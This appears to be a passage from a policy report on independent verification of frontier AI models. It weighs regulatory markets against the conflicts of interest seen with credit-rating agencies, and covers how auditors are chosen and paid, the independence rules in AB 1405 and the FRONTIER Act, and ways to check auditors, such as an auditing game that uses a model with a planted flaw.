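Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, was one of the four outside experts who advised on California's recommendations. She and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have argued since 2019 for what they call regulatory markets. Under their proposal, the government decides what outcome it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Companies must buy the service from one of these regulators but may choose which, so the regulators compete to find better and cheaper methods. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes IVOs, also supports such a market.

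They mainly argue that governments lack the expertise and speed to write technical rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves answer to nobody. Recent experience with testing supports the claim about governments. METR's time horizon measure went from usable to unusable within about a year, and a private verifier could replace such a measure in weeks, while a legislature might need years. Governments also struggle to match AI companies' salaries, which private organisations could do more easily. Clark's company would be a customer in this market, but it would also have to pay for the checks, so it isn't obvious whether the market would benefit him.

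Scholl opposes a market of private auditors and cites the credit-rating agencies as a warning. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that sold mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities, so an agency that was too strict risked losing business to a competitor. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for Congress, found in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

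The comparison is fair in the most important respect, because under both the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither lets the payment depend on the result, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has an incentive to report what the developer hopes to hear.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have to approve the AI verifiers' methods and could read their reports. The credit rating agencies' customers lacked this protection. Congress put the agencies under federal supervision in 2006 but forbade the supervisor to regulate how they arrived at their ratings.

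In another respect, AI verifiers would be harder to supervise than bond rating agencies. A bad bond rating shows up within a few years, when borrowers stop paying, and there are thousands of bonds to learn from. AI catastrophes are supposed to be rare. Suppose a strict verifier keeps the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, and a lenient one allows 1%. Over ten years, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe would be about 99% under the strict verifier and 90% under the lenient one. A regulator who watched only for disasters would probably see none in either case and might conclude that the lenient verifier was more efficient.

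The dispute therefore depends on whether the state can recognise a lenient verifier before anything goes wrong. If it can, competition rewards better methods, as Hadfield and Clark hope. Otherwise, companies will tend to choose the most lenient verifier. The state has a good chance of spotting leniency in adherence audits, because an inspector can read the same logs and see whether the auditor missed a broken promise. For adequacy, an inspector might disagree with the verifier and still be unable to prove it wrong.

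### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The most direct remedy is for the state to choose the auditor. After the financial crisis, the US Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to certain securities, so that sellers could no longer shop for a good rating. The final law only required a study, and regulators never introduced the system. The FRONTIER Act lets the developer choose, but the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time. The Under Secretary could direct "a licensed IVO" to write it, which perhaps allows for a different one from the developer's usual choice. A drawback of assignment is that a verifier with guaranteed work has less reason to improve. And with only a handful of qualified groups, the state would often have just one or two to choose from.

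Under pooled funding, developers would pay a levy into a fund and the state would pay auditors from it at fixed rates, so an auditor's income would not depend on satisfying the developer. None of the American laws or bills does this. California's registration fees pay for running the register, not for audits. Very large developers could afford the levy. If each assessment cost $1 million, roughly the estimate for moderate assurance, two a year would cost such a developer $2 million. To count as very large under the FRONTIER Act, a developer must have spent an average of at least $3.3 billion a year on AI, so the levy would be at most 0.06% of that spending.

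The best evidence that these remedies work comes from pollution control. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues studied environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported far more honestly, and the factories cut their pollution.

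The experiment can't show which of the changes mattered most. It also depended on a measurement that someone else could repeat with the same kind of instrument. An adherence audit is similar, because a second auditor can check the same logs. When verifiers judge adequacy, assigning them and funding them well would give them less reason to please the developer, but the regulator would still have no reliable measurement to check their judgement against.

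Fees are only one source of conflict. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act bar an auditor if it or the company it audits has a financial interest in the other. AB 1405 also bars registered auditors with any "financial, business, employment, or other interest or relationship" that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. The difference could matter for Accenture, Anthropic's first choice as an embedded evaluator, which runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A lawyer could argue that this gives neither company a financial interest in the other, but it is plainly a business relationship. Certified accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of AB 1405's rules, presumably because their own professional board already supervises them.

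Job prospects create a subtler conflict, because an auditor who hopes to work for the developer has a reason to be lenient. An early version of AB 1405 barred auditors from joining an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law only stops them from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit. People often move between these organisations. Among the contributors to the Carnegie report, one writer has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works for the California office that receives the incident reports. This doesn't mean that their advice was biased. A strict ban on such moves would shrink an already small group of experts, because many would not become auditors if it closed off their best-paid alternatives.

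### Who checks the auditor

Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if the verifier's plan was materially misleading, if it lost its independence, or if new technology made its methods obsolete. A verifier would also lose its licence if models it had verified failed to reach the acceptable level of risk mitigation, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This exception encourages verifiers to be strict, because recommending a fix can protect their licence. It might make them too strict, leading to long lists of recommendations that serve mainly to protect the verifier.

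The threat of revoking a verifier's licence is credible only if other verifiers could take over its clients. If two verifiers served every large developer and one lost its licence, the other could hardly take on all its clients within months. Accounting has had a similar problem since 2002, when the collapse of Arthur Andersen reduced the five largest firms to four and gave governments good reason to avoid losing another. The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how many verifiers exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

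The bill would protect verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed, unless someone showed by clear and convincing evidence that their wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. Carelessness alone would not remove this protection. The bill forbids verifiers to knowingly misrepresent material facts but sets no fine for doing so, although they could lose their licence. Without some immunity, few small non-profits would take on the work, because one lawsuit could bankrupt them. But if neither courts nor fines punish careless work, the regulator has to find it.

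American accounting already has an auditor of auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. It inspects audit firms and gets most of its money from fees on the companies whose accounts those firms audit. The FRONTIER Act has no separate body of this kind, but the Under Secretary could order a new assessment to reproduce or validate a verifier's findings.

Occasional checks would often miss reports that are too lenient. Suppose verifiers produce 20 reports a year and four are too lenient. If the regulator repeats two reports chosen at random, it has a 37% chance of including at least one of the four. If it repeats five, the chance is 72%. With so few reports, the regulator could repeat a large share of them if it could find enough qualified people who had not worked on the originals.

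A regulator could also test the verifiers with an auditing game. It could give every verifier the same model with a planted flaw, under the same conditions as a real assessment, and compare their reports. A verifier that missed a flaw its competitors found would have to explain why. If all of them missed it, the regulator would know that a clean report from any of them is little evidence that a model lacks that kind of flaw.
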